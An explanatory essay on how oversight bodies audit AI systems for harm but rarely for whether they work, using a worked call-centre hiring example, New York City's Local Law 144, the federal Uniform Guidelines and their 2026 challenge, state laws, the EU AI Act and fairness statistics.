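# When oversight bodies audit AI systems for harm but not for whether they work

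## What an audit for harm checks and what an audit for function checks

An AI audit is a check on an AI system by someone other than its builders, meant to hold somebody accountable for the result. Regulators, consultancies, journalists and academics audit systems ranging from welfare software to chatbots, and they use the word "audit" for very different checks.

Suppose 1,000 people, 500 men and 500 women, apply to a call-centre company. Each answers six questions on video, software turns the answers into a score from 0 to 100, and recruiters interview only those who score 70 or more. The vendor promises that high scorers will be good at the job. An auditor could check whether the tool lets men and women through at different rates, or whether the people who get through do the job better than those who don't. The two results have little to do with each other. Software that scored applicants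 at random would probably let men and women through at similar rates, but its scores wouldn't predict who would be good at the job.

A harm audit looks for specified bad outputs or effects, such as unequal selection rates or dangerous content, while a function audit checks whether the system does its stated job for the people and in the setting where an organisation uses it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes a "functional audit" in much the same terms and lists it separately from audits of safety, legal compliance and large-scale impact. It adapts these categories from a list of things to monitor after release that Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew up for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*.

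*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) gives the most usable definition of "audit": an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, for the sake of accountability. "Independent" excludes the engineers' own tests, but a separate team inside the same company qualifies. "Identified target" excludes studies of toy models that researchers trained for the purpose. The expectations can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as exact as a numerical threshold, and the definition doesn't specify what they must be about. An auditor who looked only at pass rates and one who looked only at job performance have therefore both done an audit, so hearing that a tool "passed its audit" isn't enough to know which was checked.

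Birhane and colleagues also collected 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022 and divided them into audits of products, models or algorithms; audits of datasets; audits of the wider "ecosystem" of people and institutions around a system; and commentary on auditing itself. Some form of the word "bias" appeared in 32.5% of the abstracts on products, models and algorithms. They then compared academia with six other domains, including journalism, law firms and government. Function audits do exist, but their summary lists failures of function among the concerns of only some groups, including academics, government bodies and consultancies but not journalists or law firms.

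### Who orders an audit, who does it and who relies on it

The vendor of the call-centre tool might order an audit to reassure customers. The employer might order one because the law requires it, as New York City's Local Law 144 does for automated hiring tools. A reporter might also audit the tool without anyone ordering it.

Birhane and colleagues call an auditor internal if it has a contractual relationship with the organisation under audit and external if it has none, so a consultancy hired by the vendor is internal. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, call any third-party firm external. The contract seems the better dividing line because it shows who could set the audit's scope. For example, HireVue, which sells hiring assessments, commissioned the consultancy ORCAA to audit one of its products and, as Birhane and colleagues report, itself decided what the evaluation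 would cover.

An auditor's access matters as much as its money. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own teams typically see the training data and the inside of the model, hired third parties see part of that, and outside researchers can only enter inputs and see the outputs. An outsider could send the call-centre tool matched pairs of applicants and compare their scores, but couldn't learn who turned out to be good on the phone unless the employer shared its personnel files.

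The people who rely on an audit differ in how far they can act on its result. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes accountability as a relation to a "forum" that can demand information, discuss it and impose a sanction. A regulator can do all of this, and an employer can at least drop the vendor. A rejected applicant can usually do none of it, though she has an interest in both whether the tool treated people like her worse and whether it works well enough to judge her. Verma and colleagues add that outsiders put little trust in audits by a company's own staff, and that companies seldom share the results of those audits.

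### Five things "it works" can mean

In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, "valid and reliable" is the base on which every other quality of a trustworthy system rests. But people who say that a system works can mean at least five things, and each needs its own evidence. For the call-centre tool they look like this:

1. It runs as specified. A recording goes in, a score between 0 and 100 comes out, and the software applies the weights in its own documentation. A bug that dropped the sixth answer would be a failure here. Passing shows only that the vendor built what it meant to build.
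2. It gives stable results. The same recording gets about the same score on Monday and on Friday. This is no formality with current systems: Rao and colleagues note that AI outputs are typically non-deterministic, so the same input can lead to quite different behaviour.
3. It predicts correctly on a test set. The vendor takes recordings of, say, 300 people whose job ratings it already has, keeps them out of the training data, and checks whether the high scorers were the people with good ratings.
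4. It predicts correctly where the employer uses it. Those 300 people may have worked for a different firm and had nothing at stake in front of the camera. Real applicants rehearse, panic, or read their answers off a second screen. Somebody has to follow them into the job and compare.
5. Its use improves outcomes, which is what effectiveness means. The predictions may hold up in the call centre and still change nothing, because recruiters reading CVs already picked just as well or because managers ignore the scores. Somebody has to compare hiring with the tool against hiring without it.

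The order is rough, since a mediocre predictor can improve hiring if the old method was worse. Still, success in one sense is weak evidence of success in the next. NIST wants accuracy to be measured on test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, which narrows the gap between the vendor's 300 recordings and the real applicants but doesn't close it. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesel scandal as a reminder that a manufacturer can engineer a product to suit a known test.

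Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) explain in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* that aviation certifiers expect evidence from the same level as the requirement, so a fault that arises in the whole system needs a test of the whole system. AI auditing mostly lacks such a rule. They cite a count in which more than 57% of responsible-AI measures target the model and only 3% the full system. Their own search narrowed 4,259 documents to 58 about audits that go beyond the model to cover how the parts and the surroundings fit together. Nearly two-thirds of these proposed a method instead of applying an existing one.

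### The measures, worked through on one set of numbers

Most of these measures depend on ground truth, an independent record of what happened that an auditor compares with the tool's predictions. For the call centre, let the ground truth be whether a person meets the supervisor's standard after a year. To know this for everyone, the company would have to ignore the tool and hire all 1,000 applicants, so suppose it did.

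| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Do the job well | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Scored 70 or more | 200 | 150 | 350 |
| Scored 70 or more and do the job well | 120 | 90 | 210 |

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. The tool passed 40% of the men and 30% of the women, so the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) noted in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that audits of hiring tools centred on this ratio and rarely mentioned validation.

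Sensitivity is the share of real positives that the system finds. The tool passed 210 of the 400 people who do the job well, a sensitivity of 52.5%, and would have turned away the other 190.

Positive predictive value is the share of the system's positive predictions that turn out to be right, here 210 of 350, or 60%. Picking applicants at random would be right about 40% of the time, since 400 of the 1,000 do well. The tool therefore does better than chance, but a recruiter reading the CVs might also reach 60%.

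Reliability is the degree to which a system gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. If the company runs 100 applicants' recordings through the software twice and ten land on different sides of the cut-off, those ten applicants' prospects depend on which run counts. (NIST uses the word more broadly, to mean performing as required without failure over a period of time.) A reliable tool can still be useless. For example, software that scored applicants by the number of letters in their surnames would give each applicant the same score every time.

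Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure or prediction of what it claims to capture. The company has some evidence here, since 60% of those who scored 70 or more do well, compared with about 29% of those who scored lower (190 of 650). If both figures had been 40%, the company could not have used the cut-off to predict who would do well. The evidence supports one interpretation of the scores for one use, which is why the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (free to read in the American Educational Research Association's *Open Access files*) reject the phrase "the validity of the test". If the company starts using the same scores to choose team leaders, it needs new evidence.

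In practice, the company hires only some of the people who pass and never finds out how the other 650 would have done. After a year it can estimate the positive predictive value, but it can't work out the sensitivity. Vadlamani and colleagues count missing ground truth among the main obstacles to functional auditing, and the problem is severe in hiring. An auditor can calculate the impact ratio without ground truth, using only a list of applicants, their groups and their results. It can be done the day after the scores come in, which probably explains much of the ratio's popularity.

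### Where the two audits overlap

A hiring tool gives a score of 64 to a woman who would have been good at the job, and she never gets an interview. An audit for function would count the tool's mistake, and an audit for harm would count the job she lost because of it. False alarms also belong in both audits. Raji and colleagues recount that Michigan's MIDAS software wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment-benefit fraud, and each flag was both a malfunction and an accusation. Birhane and colleagues therefore classify "functionality failures" under types of harm.

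Unequal error rates make harm and function even harder to separate. In the table, the tool passes 60% of the men who would do well (120 of 200) but only 45% of the women who would (90 of 200), so an auditor who compares sensitivity will call it unfair to women. But among those who pass, 60% of the men (120 of 200) and 60% of the women (90 of 150) do well, so an auditor who compares positive predictive value will find nothing wrong.

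The best-known dispute in AI auditing concerned COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica examined the tool and reported that its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants. The developer answered that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score implied about the same risk whatever the defendant's race. Vadlamani and colleagues conclude from the dispute that auditors need to specify their criteria in advance. Both sides also went beyond selection rates to compare the tool's accuracy across racial groups, which required ground truth about who reoffended.

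A comparison of error rates between groups is only a harm audit if the auditor reports just the gap. A tool that found 5% of the good candidates among men and 5% among women would show no gap in sensitivity but would be nearly worthless. The comparison becomes a function audit too when the auditor also reports how high the error rates are and checks them against what the vendor promised the tool would do.

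### What counts as a split

Oversight of an AI system is split when a body with power over the system requires or performs a harm audit, but no such body requires evidence that the system does its stated job. It is still split if the vendor has an extensive validation study that no such body asks to see. The split is partial when the body does ask about function but accepts weaker evidence than the claim needs, such as a test-set score to support a promise that a hiring tool will lead to better hires.

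A sloppy function audit is a different problem from a missing one, because the oversight body did ask whether the system works. When a system's stated job is to prevent a harm, as with a filter for abusive messages, the harm audit and the function audit largely overlap.

Most of the evidence on how common the split is, and on its consequences, comes from four settings. In hiring, employers buy tools that score or rank applicants, but they find out only months later how well applicants perform, and only for the ones they hired. In policing, software forecasts where crime will happen or who will commit it, and the records used to check a forecast come largely from the police, who may have acted on it. In medicine, software reads scans or warns that a patient is getting worse. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration already review performance before granting clearance (permission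 to market a device), so the debate is over which of the five kinds of evidence they should accept. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, go through red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful or unwanted outputs so that developers can fix them before release, but these models have no single stated job for a function audit to test.

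## What current rules require to be tested

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool until an auditor has checked it for harm, but doesn't require anyone to check that it works. Few current laws separate the two tests so completely. US federal employment law does require proof that a hiring test is valid, but only after the test has produced unequal results. The EU's AI Act requires accuracy but largely lets developers decide how accurate their systems must be. Outside medicine, where the FDA reviews performance before granting clearance, few rules set a minimum level of performance.

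### New York City's bias audit, step by step

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, covers software that makes a prediction or classification and substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement about whom to hire or promote. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defines a prediction to include an assessment of a candidate's "fit for the job or likelihood of success". A tool can therefore be covered because its vendor says it identifies good workers, but the law doesn't require anyone to show that it does.

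The auditor begins with records of how the tool has treated real applicants. These can come from several employers hiring for different kinds of job. If the records are insufficient, the auditor can use test data. The city's only requirement for test data is an explanation of where they came from and why the auditor needed them. Pooling different jobs can hide a gap at one employer. It would also ruin a validity study, since a score that predicts good work in a call centre may not predict it in accountancy.

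Next the auditor sorts the applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so that Black women, for example, form a separate category. The auditor may not use software to guess people's race or sex. The auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

Under the city's rules, the auditor then calculates a rate for each category. If the tool picks who goes forward, this is the selection rate, the share of the category that the tool picked. If the tool gives scores, it is the scoring rate, the share of the category that scored above the median for everyone in the sample. The auditor uses these rates to calculate each category's impact ratio.

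The choice of rate can make a large difference to the impact ratio. In the call-centre example, the cut-off of 70 decides who gets an interview, and the ratio for women at that cut-off was 0.75. But the software only produces scores, so an auditor would use the median. If 275 of the 500 men and 225 of the 500 women scored above the median, the scoring rates would be 55% and 45%, and the employer would publish a ratio of 0.82. An auditor can use the median without knowing each employer's cut-off, but it may not match the cut-off that any employer uses.

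The employer has to post a summary on its website with the rates, the ratios, the number of applicants in each category and the source of the data. At least ten business days before using the tool, it also has to tell applicants who live in the city that it will use one and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A notice that lists "communication skills" would meet this requirement, and the employer needs no evidence that the scores are related to communication.

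Local Law 144 doesn't require a tool to meet the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms that the law doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply. An employer breaks the law by failing to have the audit done, publish the results or give the required notice. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for a later one.

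The auditor can't have helped build the tool, and can't work for or have a material financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. A vendor can commission the audit, but the employer must make sure it was done within the past year. The required calculations are only a minimum, so an auditor can add a validity study, but the employer has no reason to pay for one.

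### The Uniform Guidelines: proof of validity once harm appears

Federal employment law links the two tests and puts the harm test first. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court applied Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination, to an employer that required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without discriminatory intent.

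Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. A case now runs in three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer has to demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer manages that, the worker can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

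Title VII doesn't define "job related". The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, give a method for proving that a selection procedure is job related. One of those agencies was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII against private employers.

The method starts with selection rates, which federal enforcement agencies assess using the four-fifths rule as a guide. A gap smaller than the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and in practice, and a larger one may not count if it is based on only a handful of people. An employer with a ratio of 0.81 has therefore not proved that its selection process has no adverse impact.

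Once a selection process shows adverse impact, the employer has to produce evidence that it is valid, and the Guidelines recognise three kinds:

- Criterion-related validity means data showing that scores predict, or correlate with, important parts of the work. The call-centre company would compare its employees' scores with their supervisors' ratings.
- Content validity means that the test is a representative sample of the job. Six questions on video might not qualify, but a set of mock calls from angry customers probably would.
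- Construct validity means that the test measures a trait, such as patience, and that the trait matters for doing the job well.

For a criterion-related study, the relationship should generally be statistically significant at the 0.05 level, but the Guidelines set no minimum correlation. In the call-centre example, the correlation between passing the cut-off and doing the job well is about 0.30. With 1,000 people, a correlation that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the company would have a decent case if it had actually hired all 1,000 and followed them for a year. This would be evidence for the fourth sense of "it works", correct prediction where the employer uses the tool. No rule here requires comparing hiring with the tool to hiring without it.

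The Guidelines define discrimination to include using a procedure that has adverse impact and that the employer can't validate. If the employer loses in court, a judge can order it to stop using the procedure and pay lost wages.

The Guidelines explicitly exempt employers from validating selection procedures that produce no adverse impact. An employer whose software scored applicants at random would therefore probably never have to conduct a validity study. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Civil Rights Act's question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" That description fits tools that produce adverse impact, but Title VII does not require employers to answer the question for other tools.

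### The 2026 challenge to the Guidelines

Since April 2025, the Trump administration has been trying to end disparate-impact enforcement. In February 2026, the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the agency's reading of Title VII was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered on 9 June in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concluding that the Guidelines are both unlawful and unconstitutional.

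The opinion's constitutional argument is that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer that fears liability will watch its racial numbers and adjust its decisions to fix them, which is itself racial discrimination. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White candidates had done better on New Haven's promotion exam for firefighters, and the city threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit.

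The opinion also objects that the validation rules are burdensome. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity, and argues that a typical employer can't understand them. Its shrewder point, made in a footnote, is that employers often can't know whether a tool has no adverse impact, and so is exempt, until they have analyzed their results by race and sex. In practice, then, nearly all employers end up doing the analysis.

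The Office of Legal Counsel would replace validation with a presumption that selection procedures are job-related. An employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and only "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness" could create liability. The call-centre company could probably meet that standard without any data on how its recruits perform, by arguing that people who speak clearly on video are likely to speak clearly on the phone. Random scoring would presumably still fail if a worker could find out that the scores were random and show that they caused a disparate impact.

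This is a much weaker function test than the one in the Guidelines, and its legal support is disputable. The opinion relies on *Inclusive Communities* (2015), a Supreme Court decision about housing, for the idea that an employer need only show a reasonable way of serving a valid interest. But the words Congress chose for employment, "job related" and "business necessity", seem to require more than convenience.

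The opinion doesn't change the statute. Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable. Federal agencies have still acted on it. The government's personnel office, OPM, issued an interim rule that removed the Guidelines from the regulations on federal hiring, with an effective date of 31 July, according to the law firm NT Lakis.

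Under the OPM rule, federal agencies must still use hiring practices that are job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis, whether or not the results are unequal. The requirement that these practices work therefore no longer depends on a finding of harm, which is roughly the reverse of New York City's law. The Guidelines used to specify what evidence would satisfy this requirement, but the OPM announcement doesn't.

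The EEOC has planned two separate rules for private employers. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026), one would rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, including the method of validation, and the other would rescind the duty to keep records. The agency listed the first at the final-rule stage, although it had never published a proposal. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the rescission has gone to the White House for review, one of the last steps before publication. The agency projected a final rule in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027, so the Guidelines would still be in force in December 2026 even if it kept to that schedule.

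On 24 June, two weeks after the Justice Department called the Guidelines unconstitutional, the White House office that reviews federal paperwork approved an extension of the record-keeping duty without change. The approval runs until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association. The EEOC's plan to abolish the duty appeared about a week later.

### What would survive in statute and case law

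Title VII contains both the disparate-impact claim and the job-relatedness defence, and no agency can repeal them. The employment law firm Ogletree therefore expects rescission to have a narrower effect than the headlines suggest. Workers and state regulators could still challenge a tool with a disparate impact, and the employer would still have to prove that the tool was job-related. But the employer would lose the standard way of proving it and the safe harbour that came from following an official method.

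Courts might still use that method. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court gave great weight to earlier EEOC guidelines on testing and rejected an employer's validation study that fell short of them. Industrial psychologists also have professional standards for validity that don't depend on the EEOC. Ogletree says it is an open question how courts will respond, and advises employers to keep their validation records. If judges adopted the Justice Department's reading instead, the term "job related" in the statute would mean very little.

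Enforcement is already weaker. Seyfarth notes that the EEOC has committed to relying on disparate impact as little as possible. That leaves enforcement to private plaintiffs and the states, but rejected applicants can seldom see other applicants' scores. Applicant records matter more than the validation method because an employer has to prove validity only after someone shows adverse impact. That is hard to show if employers stop recording the race and sex of the people they reject.

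New York City's audits could partly fill that gap, because their impact ratios appear on public websites. A ratio of 0.6 has no consequence under Local Law 144, but it could help a worker with the first step of a Title VII case, and the employer would then have to defend the tool's validity. So the city's harm audit can lead to a test of whether the tool works, as long as the federal framework is in place.

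### State rules on automated hiring

State law mostly follows the same pattern of harm first and function later, if at all.

California's civil rights regulations have explicitly covered automated hiring systems since October 2025. They make an employer's anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case, along with the quality and results of the tests and the employer's response to them, but they don't require anyone to test a tool. An employer can use proof that the tool is job-related as a defence, much as it can under Title VII. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reported in July that state lawmakers were also advancing bills with new testing and transparency duties for employers and developers.

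A second set of California rules, from the state's privacy agency, comes closer to requiring that tools work. From January 2027, people will be able to opt out of some automated decisions. An employer can refuse an opt-out from a tool that it uses only to assess applicants' ability to do the job, provided that the tool "works for the business's purpose" and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Rules rarely include both conditions. But these rules don't define a measure of "works", set a threshold or require an outside auditor, so an employer can largely decide for itself that its tool works.

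An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI in a way that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or using postal codes as a stand-in for one. Employers must also tell people that they use AI in employment decisions. The amendment doesn't require employers to test whether their AI discriminates or whether it works. An employer would have to look at its selection rates to know whether it is complying, but nothing in the amendment gives it a reason to look at validity.

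Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, Senate Bill 24-205, which required companies to take reasonable care against "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions, including hiring. Companies that used AI systems for these decisions had to complete an annual impact assessment that included the metrics they used to evaluate performance. Developers had to describe how they had evaluated a system before selling it. The act only required companies to document performance, so a company that recorded dismal accuracy would still have met that part of it. Legislators delayed the start date from February to June 2026 and were still debating a rewrite when their 2026 session began.

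### Policing: council votes and a ban

No general US law requires a police department to show that its forecasting software works. Some cities partly address this with surveillance technology ordinances, which typically require the police to get the city council's approval before they acquire a system.

Oakland's 2018 ordinance is one of the more detailed. The police must submit a report on the technology's likely impact, including on civil rights. The council must then decide that the benefits outweigh the costs and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would be as effective. Every year afterwards, the police must report information, including crime statistics, that helps the public assess whether the technology has achieved its purpose. San Francisco adopted a similar duty in 2019.

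These reports concern effectiveness, the fifth and hardest sense of "it works", which the hiring rules don't cover. The standard of evidence is low, though. A department can report that burglaries fell by 10% after it installed a system, even if they fell just as much in the next city without the system. The ordinances don't require a comparison group or an independent evaluator, and the department that wants to keep the technology writes the report. A council can end the use of a system it finds inadequate, but no particular result requires it to.

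Other rules ban certain uses of AI instead of requiring tests. Oakland later banned predictive policing. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies even to accurate systems, because its rationale is that people should be judged on what they have done.

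The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. Police can still use software to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. The ban also generally doesn't cover forecasts of where crime will happen, because they don't assess individuals. Some tools that use more than a profile to estimate a person's risk of offending count as "high-risk" under the Act and must meet its accuracy requirement.

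### General duties of accuracy

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the most prominent rule in any general AI law on whether systems work. It applies to high-risk systems, which include tools for filtering job applications and some police software. Developers must design these systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. They must also state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires them to test each system against metrics and thresholds that they have defined in advance and that suit its intended purpose.

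This would catch software that scored people at random, at least if its developer reported honestly. But Article 15 doesn't set a minimum accuracy or name a metric, and it leaves benchmarks to future work that the European Commission is supposed to encourage. The developer of the call-centre tool could declare an accuracy of 67%, because out of 1,000 applicants the tool passes 210 who do well and rejects 460 who don't. Rejecting all 1,000 would be 60% accurate, because 600 of them don't do well. The developer could also measure the 67% on its own test set rather than on the employer's applicants.

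For hiring tools and most of the other uses on the high-risk list, the developer also checks its own compliance, with no outside body involved before sale. National authorities can investigate later, and fines run up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act tests for harm in a similarly open-ended way: developers have to examine their training and test data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, but there is no required impact ratio. (General-purpose models come under separate provisions, which require adversarial testing of the most capable ones.)

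Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and policing. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, largely because the technical standards weren't ready. Those standards are supposed to turn "appropriate" into something an engineer can check, which Article 15 itself does not do.

The nearest equivalent in the United States, NIST's risk management framework, is voluntary. It recommends that organisations show a system is valid and reliable before deploying it, document how far the results generalise, and evaluate fairness and bias. Organisations can choose their own tests and thresholds, and ignoring the framework carries no penalty unless a law or contract refers to it.

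Federal agencies face firmer rules for their own AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, applies to "high-impact" uses, where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on someone's rights or safety. Before deployment, the agency must run tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes. It must also write an impact assessment that states the system's purpose and expected benefit, supports the benefit with metrics or qualitative analysis, and considers the effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who didn't build the system must review the assessment. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system's performance.

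The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply and required them to stop using noncompliant systems, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver. As written, its requirements come closer to a full function audit than anything in the hiring laws, because they cover both performance in real conditions and benefit. But the agency that wants to use the system still chooses the measure and the threshold, and "qualitative analysis" could mean anything from a careful study of case files to favorable comments from a few managers.

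Several rules require AI systems to work, but nearly all of them let the organisation that builds or uses the system decide what counts as working. Harm tests can be vague too, but the impact ratio at least has a formula that two auditors would apply in the same way. Consumer protection law protects against vendors' false claims, but only after the sale. The table shows what each regime requires.

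| Regime | Harm test required | Function test required | Who tests, and against what |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yes, yearly impact ratios | No | Independent auditor; no pass mark |
| Uniform Guidelines, for private employers (EEOC plans to rescind) | Yes, through records of selection rates | Only after adverse impact | Employer; four-fifths rule as trigger, then a validity study |
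| Title VII as the Office of Legal Counsel reads it | No | No, the law presumes job-relatedness | Worker must prove that the practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists |
| Federal hiring after the OPM rule | No impact ratio, but discrimination is unlawful | Yes, practices must be job-related | Hiring agency; no numerical threshold |
| California civil rights regulations | No, but testing counts as evidence | Only as a defence | Employer; no fixed threshold |
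| California privacy rules (from January 2027) | Condition for refusing an opt-out | Condition for refusing an opt-out | Employer; "works" has no set measure |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | No, but discriminatory effects are unlawful | No | Nobody |
| Colorado Senate Bill 24-205, as passed in 2024 | Yes, in a yearly impact assessment | Partly, by listing performance metrics | Company using the system; no threshold |
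| Oakland surveillance ordinance | Yes, a report on civil-rights impact | Partly, yearly information on effectiveness | Police report; council judges |
| EU AI Act, crime-prediction ban | Not applicable | Not applicable | No test result lifts the ban |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, examination of data for bias | Yes, "appropriate" accuracy | Usually the developer; sets its own thresholds |
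| NIST framework | Voluntary | Voluntary | Any organisation; chooses its own tests |
| Federal agencies' high-impact AI (M-25-21) | Yes, in an impact assessment | Yes, testing before use and monitoring after | Agency; sets its own measures, waivers possible |

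## What a harm test can prove, and the arguments over keeping it separate

New York City's bias audit and the federal Guidelines both start from selection rates. An impact ratio from a large sample is good evidence of whether a tool passes one group more often than another. It is no evidence that the tool works, and simple arithmetic shows that a tool can have a good impact ratio and still work badly.

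### A random tool with a perfect ratio

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, the software gives each of them a random number, and the company hires the 200 with the highest numbers. On average it hires 100 men and 100 women. Both expected selection rates are 20%, which gives an impact ratio of 1, the best possible result, even though the scores don't predict who would do the job well.

To see what the company loses, suppose half of all applicants would do the job well. Then 100 of the 200 random picks do well. Now suppose a tool's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with job performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Industrial psychologists estimate the value of such a tool with a method that Taylor and Russell published in 1939, which treats scores and performance as two bell curves (normal distributions), each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation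 of 1.

1. The top 20% of a normal distribution starts 0.84 standard deviations above the average, so the cut-off is a score of 0.84.
2. Applicants with a score of x have an average performance of 0.3x. Individuals vary around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.954.
3. Since half of all applicants would do well, "doing well" means a performance above 0. The chance of this for an applicant with score x is Φ(0.3x / 0.954), where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z.
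4. An applicant right at the cut-off has a 60% chance of doing well. The average score among those hired is 1.40, which gives a 67% chance, and averaging over everyone above the cut-off also gives about 67%.

The company therefore gets about 134 good employees instead of 100 out of the 200. If men and women have the same spread of scores, this tool's expected ratio is also 1, so an auditor who looked only at selection rates couldn't tell the two tools apart.

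A system that doesn't work can still pass a stricter harm test. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of fairness definitions, notes that a completely random predictor satisfies both equal selection rates and "equalized odds" (equal error rates across groups).

Equal selection rates can conceal discrimination. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) describes an organisation that picks unqualified members of a group to justify rejecting the group later. In the example, a hostile employer could use the better tool to choose 100 men and then draw 100 women by lot. The impact ratio would be 1, but 67 of the men and only 50 of the women would do well, and the employer could cite that difference the next year as a reason to reject women. According to *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), such masking is particularly easy when the standard is equal selection rates.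 An auditor could catch it only by checking how accurate the tool's predictions are within each group, which is part of a function audit.

The ratio can also mislead in the other direction, because a low ratio may be due to chance, especially at a small employer. With 1,000 applicants and 200 places, random selection produces a ratio below 0.8 about 7% of the time. With 50 men, 50 women and 20 places, it does so about 45% of the time, because a split of 12 to 8 is enough to push the ratio below 0.8.

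### How to improve the ratio by making the tool worse

Suppose another tool passes 150 of 500 men (30%) and 90 of 500 women (18%), for an impact ratio of 0.60. The vendor could look for the cause of the gap. Or it could pick 60% of the applicants at random and give each a 24% chance of passing by lottery, matching the tool's overall pass rate. The software would decide only the other 40% of cases.

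- Men: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 24% = 26.4%
- Women: 0.4 × 18% + 0.6 × 24% = 21.6%
- Impact ratio: 21.6 / 26.4 = 0.82

The tool now clears the four-fifths threshold. It still passes 240 people, but 144 of them are chosen by lottery. If two-thirds of the software's picks would be good employees, compared with half of those chosen by lottery, the number of good employees among the 240 falls from 160 to 136. The published audit would show only the improvement on the four-fifths test.

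The numbers are this neat because the groups are the same size. With 800 men and 200 women, the lottery would need a 27.6% chance to keep the total constant, and the ratio would be 0.83. An expected ratio of 0.82 is close enough to the threshold that the result in any one year could easily fall below it. And if the software had been wrongly rejecting good women, the lottery would give some of them the places they deserved, but nobody would find the fault.

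In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) mathematically derived something very similar to a lottery. They wanted risk scores that meant the same in two groups (calibration) and gave both groups equal error rates. When the true rates of the outcome differ between the groups, only a perfect predictor can be calibrated and also equalise both false positives and false negatives. So they settled for equalising one kind of error, or one weighted sum of the two.

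Their algorithm picks a random share of the group that the predictor serves better and replaces those members' individual predictions with the group's average. Suppose the error rate is 0.2 in that group and 0.3 in the other, and would be 0.5 if everyone in the better-served group received the average. Replacing the predictions for a third of that group raises its error rate to 0.3, matching the other group's. Pleiss and colleagues proved that, with the predictors available, no other method can meet the same conditions with a lower error rate. They also called the method "fundamentally unsatisfactory", since few doctors or judges would accept decisions that partly depend on chance.

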